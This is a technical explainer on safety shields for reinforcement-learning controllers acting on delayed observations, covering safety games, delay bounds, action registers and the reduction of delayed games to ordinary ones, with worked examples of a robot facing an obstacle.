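# Safety shields for agents acting on delayed observations

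## What a shield does and how late observations defeat it

A safety shield is a program that checks an automatic controller's actions before they take effect and allows only those after which the system can still stay safe. Engineers use shields when a controller is too complicated to verify, as with software that has learned to drive or fly by trial and error. They compute the shield beforehand from a description of what must never happen, such as a collision or an overflowing tank, and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The computation does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions.

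Most shields assume that the state they read is the system's current state. On a real machine this is rarely true, because sensing, computing and sending data take time, so the newest reading describes the recent past. A delay-resilient shield keeps its guarantee for delays up to a stated limit. The easiest way to see what that requires is to build an ordinary shield and then feed it old data.

Many of these controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect as much reward as possible in the long run.

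That procedure does not rule out disaster, because the agent has to try actions to learn what they do, and some of them will be harmful. Designers can penalize harmful actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a trained agent acting on its best current knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones. A shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices, both during and after training.

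### The safety game

Checking one step ahead is not enough to tell a safe action from an unsafe one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if it is parked but cannot avoid a crash if it is moving fast. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank that holds 100 litres and must stay below that level. While the inlet valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Opening it can therefore add at least six litres, so the shield has to keep it closed at any level above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is still within its limit, but if the valve opened, the level could reach 100 before the valve was allowed to close.

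Researchers find such limits by solving a safety game, a two-player game on a graph whose nodes are the states of the system, some of them marked unsafe. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows for it. The agent loses if play reaches an unsafe state and wins if play continues forever without reaching one. Treating the environment, such as the wind or a pedestrian, as an opponent covers every behaviour in the model, likely or unlikely. Könighofer and colleagues get such a game from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities, by deleting the probabilities and letting the environment choose the next state. As a result, a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

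Write T(s, a) for the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for ever, and the standard way to compute it is to start too large and cut:

1. Put every state that is not unsafe into W.
2. Remove a state s if every action a has at least one outcome in T(s, a) that lies outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

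Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the passes with a delivery drone on a grid, where wind can turn a move north or east into a diagonal one. In the part of the grid they draw, there is one cell next to a building where the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The first pass removes that cell. The second removes cells from which the wind can force a crash in two steps, and the third removes those from which it can force one in three. The passes must stop because the graph is finite, and the total work grows only linearly with the size of the graph.

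*What's to Come is Still Unsure?* (Chen, Fränzle and colleagues, 2018) restates the classical theorem that in a safety game with full information, exactly one of the two players can force a win. So from any state removed from W, the environment can force the system into an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. The computation assumes the worst about the environment, but under that assumption it removes no state from which the agent could guarantee safety.

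With W in hand, the permitted actions follow at once:

ρ(s) = { a : T(s, a) ⊆ W }

An action is permitted in s if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Each permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action, so the agent can choose any of them at each step without running out. This rule ρ is called the maximally permissive strategy because it allows every action that any winning strategy allows. According to Cano and colleagues, shield designers want it because it disables an action exactly when allowing the action would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) adds that the strategy is unique and memoryless where it exists. Memoryless means that ρ needs only the current state as input, with no record of how the system got there. This is convenient, but relying on the current state causes problems when observations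 are delayed.

### A robot and an obstacle

For example, suppose a robot faces an obstacle across a gap of g cells, where g is a whole number capped at 10. In each time step, the robot first goes forward (the gap shrinks by 1), holds (no change) or backs off (the gap grows by 1). Then the obstacle either stays where it is or closes the gap by 1. A gap of 0 or less is a collision.

The computation starts with W = {1, 2, …, 10}. From any of these gaps the robot can back off, and even if the obstacle then closes in, the gap ends up no smaller than before (at the cap of 10 it may drop to 9, which is harmless). The first pass therefore removes nothing and W stays as it is. The permitted actions come from the worst case, in which the obstacle always closes in:

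| Action | Worst gap after the step | Permitted when |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | g − 2 | g ≥ 3 |
| Hold | g − 1 | g ≥ 2 |
| Back off | g | g ≥ 1 |

This table is the whole undelayed shield. It works because the robot can retreat as fast as the obstacle advances. If the obstacle could close in by 2, backing off from a gap of 1 might end in a collision, so the first pass would remove 1 from W. The second pass would remove 2, because backing off from there can lead to 1, and later passes would remove larger gaps until W was empty, within ten passes. Even a gap of 10 would be removed, although the crash might be many steps away. No shield exists for that game. Könighofer and colleagues note that the practical solution in such cases is to lower the safety requirement, if the application permits it.

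An engineer can attach the table to the robot in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent the set of safe actions before it chooses. At a gap of 2, the agent would choose between "hold" and "back off". A post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe, so at a gap of 2 it would replace "forward" with one of those two actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both arrangements for learning agents and called them preemptive and post-posed shielding.

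The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield depends mostly on the learner. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, and for these a pre-shield is simple to add and leaves the final decision with the agent. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has a fixed policy and was designed without a shield in mind. However, it can disturb learning, because the agent may receive a reward for an action it didn't choose. Both kinds are equally safe because they apply the same ρ.

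A shield works as intended when it reads the current state. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages on a grid it shared with a second drone, which they modeled as actively seeking a collision. Over five runs, the agent with a pre-shield never violated the safety rule, and it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed.

### The same shield with old observations

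Now suppose the newest observation is two steps old. This delay is usually written δ, so here δ = 2. The gap has been 5 for some time. From now on, the robot's policy proposes "forward" and the obstacle moves closer at every step. The shield still applies the table above, but to the gap from two steps ago.

| Time step | True gap | Gap the shield reads | Shield's ruling on "forward" | Correct ruling |
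|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | permit | permit |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | permit | permit |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | permit | block |
| 3 | −1 | – | collision | – |

Only one of the three rulings, the one at step 2, is wrong. The robot was still in the winning region then, and with a fresh reading the shield would have permitted only backing off. The gap would then have stayed at least 1 indefinitely.

The error was to assume that the state given to ρ is the state in which the action takes effect. ρ(5) lists the actions that are safe at a gap of 5, but at step 2 the gap was 1. The winning region and every line of the table were correct. The model of the obstacle was also correct, since the obstacle never moved more than one cell per step, so a better model of it would not have helped. People usually warn about a different failure with shields, in which the model wrongly marks a dangerous state as harmless.

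Delayed observations are a greater problem for shields designed to interfere as little as possible. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, observe that such a shield has to find the latest moment at which it can still enforce safety. This leaves no slack, so if its data is at all late, the system can pass that moment before the shield acts. A cruder shield that brakes far too early might tolerate a two-step delay even though it wasn't designed to.

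Old data can also make the shield too strict. Suppose the gap was 1 two steps ago, and the robot has since backed up twice while the obstacle stayed put. The true gap is now 3 and "forward" is safe, but the shield still uses the old gap of 1 and only lets the robot back up again.

Adding a fixed margin to the table works for this robot. Two steps can shrink the gap by at most four cells, so the shield could permit "forward" only at a reading of 7 or more and "hold" only at 6 or more, and otherwise force the robot to back off. But this margin can be larger than necessary because it allows for two forward moves even if the robot has just held still twice, in which case a reading of 5 would be enough for "forward". In some games, no rule based on the reading alone works, whatever the margin.

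Chen and colleagues constructed a game in which the memoryless rule described above fails under delay, even though a winning strategy exists. From a junction, play moves to one of two positions. Action a is fatal at one, and action b is fatal at the other. With current information, the controller wins by taking the harmless action at each position. With information one full round old (which they call delay 2, because they count each player's move separately), the newest observation when the controller must act is still the junction. Any fixed response to that observation is fatal at one of the two positions, so the controller can win only if it also remembers its own last move, from which it can work out where it is heading. A delay-resilient shield therefore stores the actions taken since the newest observation (the action register) and checks each new action against every state the system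 may have reached by now (the forward set).

### Where the delay comes from and what to ask of a shield

Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute delay to the collection, processing and transmission of data, and conclude that it is present in almost any real control problem. Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020) give more concrete examples in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*. In cooperative driving, cars learn about each other by radio, and the communication protocols severely restrict how often a car may send certain messages so that the shared channel does not clog. Computer vision also causes delay, because it takes many processing steps to get from a camera image to a statement such as "pedestrian, eight metres ahead". Delay can also occur between the controller's decision and the moment the action takes effect.

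In the driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, a pedestrian can move one metre in any direction in each half-second time step. If the car's observation is two steps old, the pedestrian may be up to two metres from the reported position, and the car's next action has to be safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached.

A shield for delayed observations should extend the undelayed guarantee to cover uncertainty about the current state. As long as the newest observation is at most δ steps old and the environment behaves as the model allows, every action the shield permits must keep the system safe from then on, whichever of the possible current states is the true one. There must also always be at least one such action. The best shield that meets these requirements is again the one that leaves the agent the most freedom.

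Such a shield may not exist. Chen and colleagues note that being able to win without delay is necessary but not sufficient for winning under delay, and that the same holds between a smaller delay and a larger one. A controller that can cope with observations five steps old can also cope with observations three steps old, by waiting two steps before using them. But each added step of delay can make a winnable game unwinnable, so a shield built for δ = 2 carries no guarantee at δ = 3.

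### Where the idea came from

Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) used them to enforce a few critical properties on circuits too complex to verify in full. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use complex logic to optimise traffic, while the shield only enforces properties such as never giving both roads a green light at once. Because such a circuit cannot pause or take back a signal, they required the shield to correct a bad output in the same time step, "without delay". It could do so because it read the circuit's inputs and outputs as they occurred.

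Alshiekh and colleagues extended shielding to learning agents in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018. Also in 2018, Chen and colleagues, who were studying controllers in general and did not mention shields, showed how to solve safety games under delay more efficiently than by the obvious method of reducing them to ordinary games. In 2023, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used that algorithm to build the first delay-resilient shields and tested them in a driving simulator. They reported that earlier shielding methods had left delayed inputs out of the safety analysis. In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues still start by assuming that the shield knows the precise state, though they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic.

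The name "delay games" can mislead readers looking for the theory. In these games, which go back to work by Hosch and Landweber in the 1970s, the delayed player sees more of the opponent's moves before answering. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) explains that this lookahead helps the player representing the controller, whereas the delay that matters for shields puts the controller at a disadvantage. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) extended control under delay from games that proceed in steps to timed games, which run in real time.

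## Bounding the delay and choosing a delay model

The engineer has to choose δ before building the game for a delay-resilient shield. The choice depends on how late information can arrive, how long a time step lasts and how the network can affect messages in transit.

### From milliseconds to steps

The delay runs from the moment a sensor captures a state to the moment an action based on that state takes effect. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits it into observation delay, inference delay (the time the agent needs to pick an action) and execution delay. Besides image processing and radio links, *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* lists noise filtering, waiting behind more urgent tasks on the same computer, and motors that respond slowly as sources of delay. If the system model already includes a slow response,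 such as a car's sluggish brakes, adding it to the delay counts it twice.

The sum should use the worst-case value for each part. With average values, the shield would have no guarantee whenever a message was slower than usual. If the camera and image recognition take up to 250 ms, the radio link up to 100 ms, and the controller and brakes up to 80 ms, the bound is 430 ms.

The bound in steps is the time bound divided by the step length, rounded up. Rounding up is safe because the shield can hold a reading until the next step begins, whereas rounding down would make the shield treat a reading as newer than it is.

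The step length matters because the shield needs a separate set of permitted actions for every possible action register. With three actions (accelerate, brake, coast) there are 3^δ registers for each observed state:

| Latency | Step length | δ | Delay the shield assumes | Registers per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 ms | 0.5 s | 1 | 500 ms | 3 |
| 430 ms | 0.1 s | 5 | 500 ms | 243 |
| 510 ms | 0.5 s | 2 | 1,000 ms | 9 |
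| 510 ms | 0.1 s | 6 | 600 ms | 729 |

At 430 ms, the shorter step leaves the assumed delay unchanged and only lets the car change pedals ten times a second instead of twice. At 510 ms, it removes almost half a second of assumed delay that never occurs.

Shorter steps can also require a finer model. In the driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, cars accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², so a step of 0.5 s changes the speed by 1 m/s, and 21 speeds cover the range from 0 to 20 m/s. A step of 0.1 s changes the speed by 0.2 m/s, so the same range would need 101 speeds per car. For two cars and a latency of 430 ms, the shorter step gives nearly 1,900 times as many combinations of speeds and register contents, before any refinement of the positions. In his thesis, Cano Córdoba lets the register hold fewer than δ actions. Storing only two of five actions reduces the number of possible register contents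 from 243 to 9, but the shield must then allow for every possible value of the actions not stored, so it may permit less.

One extra step of delay from rounding can matter a great deal. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) constructs a decision problem in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the achievable reward, because the decisive observation arrives just in time. At d + 1 steps, every policy has a one-in-two chance of missing the best action. One extra step can also remove a guarantee of safety. Chen and colleagues computed controllers for a robot that must avoid a child in a small room with obstacles. The robot can always escape if its information is one step old, but has no guaranteed escape if the information is two steps old.

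Chen and colleagues count each player's move separately, so their delays can also be odd. An odd delay is no easier to handle than the next even delay, since the extra position the controller sees only shows the result of its own move.

### Varying delays, reordering and loss

The simplest model is constant delay, in which every reading arrives exactly δ steps after the state it describes. No reading arrives during the first δ steps, so the system needs an opening sequence of actions that is safe without any readings.

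Real networks are less regular, but Chen and colleagues proved that several kinds of irregularity reduce to the constant case:

| Delay model | What the network may do | How to reduce it to a constant delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Deliver every message exactly δ steps late | No change needed |
| Bounded varying | Deliver each message at any time up to δ steps late | Hold each message until it is δ steps old |
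| Out of order | Also let newer messages overtake older ones | Sort by timestamp, then hold |
| Bounded loss | Drop messages, provided that some reading at most δ steps old is always available | Compute spare actions in advance |

Safety can be guaranteed under varying, out-of-order delays of up to δ steps exactly when it can be guaranteed under a constant delay of δ. A controller that handles varying delays must also handle a constant delay of δ, since that is one of the possible cases. Conversely, a controller designed for a constant delay can use timestamps to hold each early message until it is δ steps old. Every message has arrived by that age, so the controller receives them in order and without gaps. The same method works for commands if the controller stamps each one with the time at which it should apply and a buffer at the actuator holds it until then.

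Lee and colleagues applied this method to learning agents. They trained simulated robots with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps and compared them with robots trained by the same algorithm under constant delays of the same lengths. The scores were close. A four-legged robot averaged 3,680 with random delays of up to 5 steps and 3,762 with a constant delay of 5. At 20 steps, the scores were 1,977 and 2,079. The random delays were uniformly distributed, so with a maximum of 20, messages arrived after 10.5 steps on average and then waited another 9.5. The agents outscored most of the rival methods, but those methods used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the waiting lowers the score.

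Holding messages back can make a shield block actions it could have allowed. In the previous section's example of the robot and obstacle, suppose δ = 2, the gap was 4 two steps ago, and the robot has held still since. The obstacle may have closed in by up to 2, so the gap is now between 2 and 4. The shield must block "forward", which needs a gap of at least 3. Suppose the current reading then arrives immediately and shows a gap of 3. The robot could safely go forward, but a shield that holds the message back for two steps still blocks the move.

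Using early readings without further checks can be dangerous, though, because an action that is safe with current information may lead to a state that no controller can keep safe once readings are late again. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a strategy for each possible age of the newest reading, and restrict the strategies for fresh readings to states that the controller can still keep safe under the longest delay. This recovers some of the lost freedom but makes the shield more complicated. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) shows that a model of varying delays has to track the current delays and as many past actions as the maximum sensing and acting delays combined. When the delays are constant, the state can omit them because they carry no information.

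So the equivalence covers only whether a controller can guarantee safety, not how many actions remain open to it. It also doesn't carry over to probabilities. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues noted that early arrivals improve control in a stochastic setting, where the expected delay is shorter than the maximum.

Message loss needs a different method, because the controller can't wait for a message that will never come. Suppose the network delivers messages immediately but may drop up to two in a row. Whenever a reading arrives, the controller computes an action for the current step and spare actions for the next two. It chooses the spares as if its information were one and two steps old, and uses a spare only if no newer reading has arrived. If the link to the actuator can also drop messages, the controller sends all three actions each time and the actuator stores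 them.

When messages can be both lost and late, it is easy to set the delay bound too low. Chen and colleagues describe their condition as at most k losses in a row and deliveries at most k steps late (2k in their count), but losses and lateness can add up. With k = 1, if the network drops one reading and delivers the next a step late, the newest available reading is briefly two steps old. Their proof only needs some reading at most k steps old to be available at every step. The engineer should therefore bound the age of the newest reading, allowing for losses and lateness together.

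### Late readings and late actions

A single δ can cover both sensing and acting because only their sum affects what happens. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for teams of agents that may each have different delays. Consider the action that takes effect at time t:

- If readings are k steps late, the agent chooses the action at time t. It has readings up to t − k and remembers its own actions up to t − 1.
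- If actions are k steps late, the agent must choose the action at time t − k. It has readings up to t − k and has already chosen its actions up to t − 1.

An agent has the same information whether the delay is in sensing or in acting, so the same decision rule works in both cases and produces each sequence of events with the same probability. An agent with a sensing delay of 2 steps and an acting delay of 3 can therefore be treated as one with a sensing delay of 5. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this equivalence to delays that aren't a whole number of steps.

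*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* gives an example of delayed actions. A box on a conveyor belt spends 8 to 10 seconds at each of four stations, and the controller must kick it off the belt at the fourth. The controller can order a kick that happens either 13 or 22 seconds later. Ordering the 22-second kick when the box reaches the second station works, because the box is certain to be at the fourth station between 20 and 24 seconds later. If the time at each station varied between 6 and 10 seconds, no order would be certain to work.

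The example also shows the limit of the equivalence, because the controller can't cancel the kick once it has ordered it. Sintes and colleagues assume that actions take effect in the order the agent chose them. Under a constant delay, this makes no difference to the guarantee. If a reading arrives early, however, a controller with only a sensing delay can use it for the very next action, while one with slow actuators has already committed to several actions. Treating an acting delay as a sensing delay is therefore unsafe if the shield relies on changing an action it has already sent. If the actuator accepts cancellations, the standard model is still safe but stricter than necessary.

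The equivalence also depends on how the system starts. When actions are late, the queue needs actions to execute before the first decision takes effect. Sintes and colleagues require the agent to choose these from the same information it would have when observations are late. An actuator that does nothing for the first δ steps may not meet this condition, and doing nothing isn't always safe. Learning also differs between the two cases, because a standard algorithm credits each reward to the wrong decision when actions are late.

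Another assumption is that no other agent can see the queue of pending actions. A second agent that could read it would know what the first was about to do, which it couldn't know if the delay were in sensing. A worst-case guarantee would still hold, because it already covers every move the environment could make. Guarantees based on probability may fail, since a controller that relies on random choices loses its advantage if its opponent sees them in advance.

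### Three meanings of "delay"

In "delay games", delay is an advantage because the delayed player sees some of the opponent's moves in advance. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann, 2023) gives an example in which this player must name a number from 1 to 4 that the opponent doesn't play in its first three moves. The player wins easily if it sees all three moves first, but if it sees only two, the opponent can play the named number on its third move.

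In games under delayed control, the kind that matters for shields, delay is a disadvantage instead. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the environment calls heads or tails and the controller must repeat the call on its next move. The controller can do this easily with current information, but with any delay it has to guess. The environment can't be sure of winning either, because it doesn't see the guess in advance.

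The two theories are still closely related, but the roles are the reverse of what the names suggest. Fränzle and colleagues proved that a controller with information δ steps old corresponds to the player who must reveal δ moves in advance, which let them carry over known complexity results. The correspondence doesn't extend to the environment, or to controllers that win with probability 1 by choosing moves at random.

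In timed games, "delay" usually means that a player chooses to wait before its next move. Both players can see the current state while they wait, so a method for solving ordinary timed games doesn't by itself protect against old data. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* studies timed games with late actions and shows that no algorithm can solve all of them if the number of pending actions is unlimited. With a limit, they reduce to ordinary timed games, which is another reason to set bounds.

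### When a message exceeds the bound

Suppose the newest reading is three steps old, but the robot's shield was built for δ = 2. The gap was 5 three steps ago, and the robot has since gone forward once and then held still twice. If the shield treats the reading as two steps old, it counts only the two holds, calculates that the gap is at least 3 and permits "forward". The gap could actually be 1, and the robot would then hit the obstacle.

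The shield can detect that its guarantee has lapsed by subtracting the timestamp of its newest reading from the current time and checking whether the result is more than δ. This requires the clocks at the sensor and the shield to agree. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) describes a robot that sends its observations to a remote computer and gets commands back. The shield runs on the robot and has access to the delay of each command the robot receives.

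After detecting a late message, a shield still has to find a safe response. The spare actions of Chen and colleagues cover missing readings only up to the bound. After that, the options depend on the game. The robot can back off, which is safe at any gap of 1 or more, however old the reading is. More generally, a shield could enlarge the forward set by one step for each further step without a reading and look for an action that is safe in every state in the set, though in some games no such action will exist.

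The alternative is to choose a larger δ from the start, which requires more registers and permits fewer actions. If a few messages arrive extremely late, a bound that covers every message may be useless in practice. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* instead uses the probabilities of different delays and requires the shield to keep the robot safe with a chosen probability.

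## Reducing the delayed game to an ordinary safety game

Once the engineer has chosen δ, the shield takes as input the newest observed state s and the action register a₁…a_δ, which lists the δ actions taken since that state, oldest first. A strategy under delay δ maps these inputs to a set of permitted actions, written ρ_δ(s, a₁…a_δ).

Chen and colleagues first define the rule more broadly, allowing it to use everything observed so far. They then turn the delayed game into an ordinary safety game with more states, which shows that the older history adds nothing. The pass-by-pass method that computes an ordinary shield can therefore also compute a delay-resilient one.

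### A game over states and registers

A state of the new game is a pair (s, a₁…a_δ). Each round has four steps:

1. The agent chooses an action a.
2. The oldest stored action, a₁, leaves the register and acts on s.
3. The environment picks the result s′ from T(s, a₁), the outcomes that the original model allows.
4. The new action a joins the end of the register.

In symbols:

T_δ((s, a₁…a_δ), a) = { (s′, a₂…a_δ a) : s′ ∈ T(s, a₁) }

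A pair is unsafe if its state s is unsafe. Repeatedly removing losing pairs leaves a winning region W_δ, and ρ_δ permits an action if every possible next pair is in W_δ.

The agent's chosen action affects the state only δ rounds later, when the action reaches the front of the register. A pair can therefore be lost even if its state looks harmless, because the register already holds actions that may end in a crash.

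Chen and colleagues describe the register as a queue between the controller and the machine, in which each action waits δ steps. The same game covers delayed sensing, where the stored actions have already been carried out but the controller has not yet observed their results.

The reduction is correct because a winning strategy for either game gives a winning strategy for the other. Any sequence of states that can occur in the delayed game can also occur in the new game, where the agent chooses each action δ rounds before it takes effect. An unsafe state therefore occurs in one game exactly when it occurs in the other. In both games, when the agent chooses the action for time t, it knows the states up to t − δ and all its own earlier actions.

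The new game is an ordinary safety game with full information, so its maximally permissive strategy is memoryless. The shield therefore needs to remember only the current pair, which consists of one observed state s and δ actions. Anything older can affect the future only through s.

A controller that follows one fixed strategy could do without the register. *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* solves Chen and colleagues' junction game this way. When the newest observation is the junction, the controller uses the position observed just before it to work out which action its strategy must have chosen there. A shield can't do this because it usually permits several actions and the agent may have picked any of them, so it has to record what the agent did.

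Cano Córdoba proves that a shield built from ρ_δ interferes as little as possible. Wherever it steps in, every other correct shield with the same delay and memory must step in too. The proof is by contradiction. If another shield allowed an action that ρ_δ blocks, an agent could take that action and the environment could respond so that play reaches a pair from which no strategy wins, so the other shield would not be correct. For a post-shield, the result holds whichever safe action it substitutes.

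### The first δ steps

To handle the blind opening moves, Chen and colleagues add a special start state in which the agent fills the whole register in a single move. Play then continues from the pair of the real starting state and that register. The controller can win under delay exactly when at least one choice of register puts this pair in W_δ.

Cano Córdoba's version lets the agent choose its opening actions one by one before the first observation arrives, using a placeholder for the missing observation. The shield permits an opening action if at least one way of filling the rest of the register leads into W_δ.

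For example, suppose the robot facing an obstacle starts at a known gap of 4, with δ = 2. It may open with any two actions except two forward moves, which could bring the gap to 0. From a gap of 2, only three of the nine openings are safe. From a gap of 1, the robot has to back off twice. If the engineer knows only a range for the starting gap, the opening has to be safe for every gap in that range.

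### From a pair to a set of possible states

The system has kept running since the newest reading, but the pair limits which states it can be in now. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the forward set as all states the system can reach from s when the agent performs the stored actions and the environment does anything the model allows. The calculation starts with s alone, applies a₁ and collects every possible outcome. It then applies a₂ to each outcome, and continues to the end of the register. It uses only the pair and the model, so the pair determines the forward set.

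In Chen and colleagues' junction game, for example, the agent's last action shrinks the forward set from two positions to one.

The shield can permit an action only if two conditions hold:

- The undelayed shield would permit the action in every state of the forward set.
- After the action, the agent will still have a safe way to continue, using only the readings that will have arrived by then.

The first condition isn't enough by itself, because the undelayed shield relies on the agent seeing the current state at every later step. Solving the game over pairs checks both conditions at once.

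### The robot and the obstacle under delay

In the robot example, count a forward move as −1, a hold as 0 and a backward move as +1, and let A be the sum of the stored actions. If the newest observed gap is g, the gap would now be g + A had the obstacle stayed put. The obstacle may have closed in at any of the δ steps since then, so the forward set contains the gaps from g + A − δ to g + A. (The cap of 10 on the gap can change this slightly, but it affects no ruling for δ below 5.)

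An action that is safe at one gap is also safe at every larger gap, so the shield only has to check the smallest member of the forward set:

| Action | Permitted without delay | Permitted under delay δ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | g ≥ 3 | g + A ≥ 3 + δ |
| Hold | g ≥ 2 | g + A ≥ 2 + δ |
| Back off | g ≥ 1 | g + A ≥ 1 + δ |

The robot loses one cell for each step of delay. In this game, the second condition holds whenever the first does, because the robot can always continue safely by backing off.

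With δ = 2, the robot needs a reading of at least 5 − A to go forward. The minimum is 3 if it has just backed off twice, 5 if it has held still, and the full fixed margin of 7 only if it has gone forward twice.

The pass-by-pass method gives the same answer. For δ = 2, 10 gaps and 9 registers make 90 pairs. The first pass removes 9 pairs in which the first stored action may cause a collision, such as a gap of 1 with a hold stored first. The second pass removes 9 more in which the second stored action may cause a collision. The third pass removes nothing, so 72 pairs remain.

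We now replay the earlier crash, in which the gap starts at 5, the policy always proposes "forward" and the obstacle always closes in. The robot was holding still before step 0. We assume the shield replaces a blocked move with "hold" if it can and "back off" otherwise.

| Time step | True gap | Observed gap | Register | Worst possible gap | Permitted | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
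| 0 | 5 | 5 | hold, hold | 3 | all three | forward |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | hold, forward | 2 | hold, back off | hold |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | forward, hold | 2 | hold, back off | hold |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | hold, hold | 1 | back off | back off |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | hold, back off | 1 | back off | back off |

The observed gap is still 5 at steps 1 and 2, as it was before the crash. But the shield now accounts for the robot having since moved forward, so it blocks the second forward move. The gap then stays at 1 as long as the obstacle keeps advancing.

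The delay makes the robot lose one move here. At step 1 the true gap was 3, so "forward" would have been safe. The shield blocked it because the obstacle could have moved in both of the steps not yet observed, though it had moved in only one. From step 2 on, the worst possible gap equals the true gap, so the shield allows the same moves as a shield with current readings.

The register doesn't remove all unnecessary caution. A robot that has backed off twice from a gap of 1 must still back off, even if the obstacle stayed put, because the obstacle might have followed it all the way. This happens more often with longer delays. At δ = 8, a robot that has held still since a reading of 10, the largest possible, can't go forward. It can still stay safe by backing off, which works at any delay.

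### When the possible states share no safe action

In other games, such as Chen and colleagues' heads-or-tails game, delay makes safety impossible to guarantee. The environment calls "left" or "right" at the end of each step, and the agent's next action must match the call. The two safe states, L and R, are named after the latest call. The undelayed shield permits only "left" in L and only "right" in R, and the agent can stay safe indefinitely by following it.

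With δ = 1 there are four pairs:

| Observed call | Stored action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L | right | Removed in the first pass: wrong answer |
| R | left | Removed in the first pass: wrong answer |
| L | left | Removed in the second pass: no safe next action |
| R | right | Removed in the second pass: no safe next action |

In the third row, the agent answered the observed call correctly, but the environment has since made another call that the agent hasn't seen. The forward set is {L, R}, and no action is safe in both states. If the agent chooses "left", the new call may have been "right", and vice versa. The winning region is therefore empty after two passes. A longer register wouldn't help, because the agent's own actions contain no information about the calls.

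The shield has to look beyond the forward set, as a small change to this game shows. Suppose the game is behind a door, and the agent can either wait outside forever or enter. With current readings, both choices are safe. With δ = 1, an agent that has been waiting knows exactly where it is, so the forward set has only one member and the undelayed shield would permit entering. But once inside, the agent would face a call it couldn't see, so the delay-resilient shield has to prevent it from entering.

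When δ ≥ 2, two pairs can have the same forward set but different permitted actions. Suppose δ = 2 and the environment has made a single call, which the agent must answer at the next step, not the current one. If the environment made the call in the older of the two unseen steps, the next reading will reveal it in time. If it made the call in the newer one, the reading will arrive one step too late. The possible current states are the same in both cases, but waiting is safe only in the first. The reduced game therefore has to track pairs, not just forward sets.

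### Losing the guarantee and relying on chance

In an ordinary safety game, the environment can force a crash from any state outside the winning region, but this doesn't necessarily hold under delay. In the reduced version of the matching game, the environment can force a crash because it sees the register, including actions that haven't yet taken effect. In the real game it doesn't see those actions, so neither side can be certain of winning. So when a delayed game has no shield, the agent can't guarantee safety, but a crash isn't inevitable.

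Guessing does not guarantee that the agent stays safe. If both sides choose at random, the agent survives each round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1,024. Chen and colleagues note that an environment that chooses at random eventually wins with probability 1.

In the 2025 journal version of *On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay*, Fränzle, Kröger, Winter and Zimmermann prove that for every fraction n/m between 0 and 1, there is a game under delay that the controller can win with exactly that probability by using a random strategy. Each side picks a number from 0 to m − 1 without seeing the other's choice, and the controller wins if the sum leaves a remainder smaller than n when divided by m. The controller picks each number with equal probability, because the environment could exploit any predictable preference. Every remainder is then equally likely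 whatever the environment does, so the controller wins with probability n/m.

They also describe a game that the controller can win with probability 1 but not with certainty. The controller wins if it picks the opposite of the environment's last choice at least once. If it tosses a coin at every step, it will almost surely succeed eventually, but it could pick wrong forever.

This kind of success isn't possible in a safety game, because the agent loses as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. If a random strategy can lead to an unsafe state, it does so after a finite number of steps, and the probability of this is above zero when the environment makes the corresponding moves. So a strategy that keeps the system safe with probability 1 never takes a risky action, and the agent could achieve the same without randomness. Random choices can improve the odds of staying safe only when no strategy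 can guarantee safety.

### Games that survive any delay

The robot can stay safe however old its readings are, while the matching game cannot be won even at δ = 1. Other games can be won only up to some maximum delay. An engineer looking for that maximum might want to know how large a delay to check.

Chen and colleagues conjectured that a controller that can win at a certain delay, exponential in the size of the game, can win at any delay, so the search can stop there. Fränzle, Winter and Zimmermann proved this in 2023. They also showed that the bound can't be much lower in general, because some games can be won up to an exponentially large delay but not beyond it.

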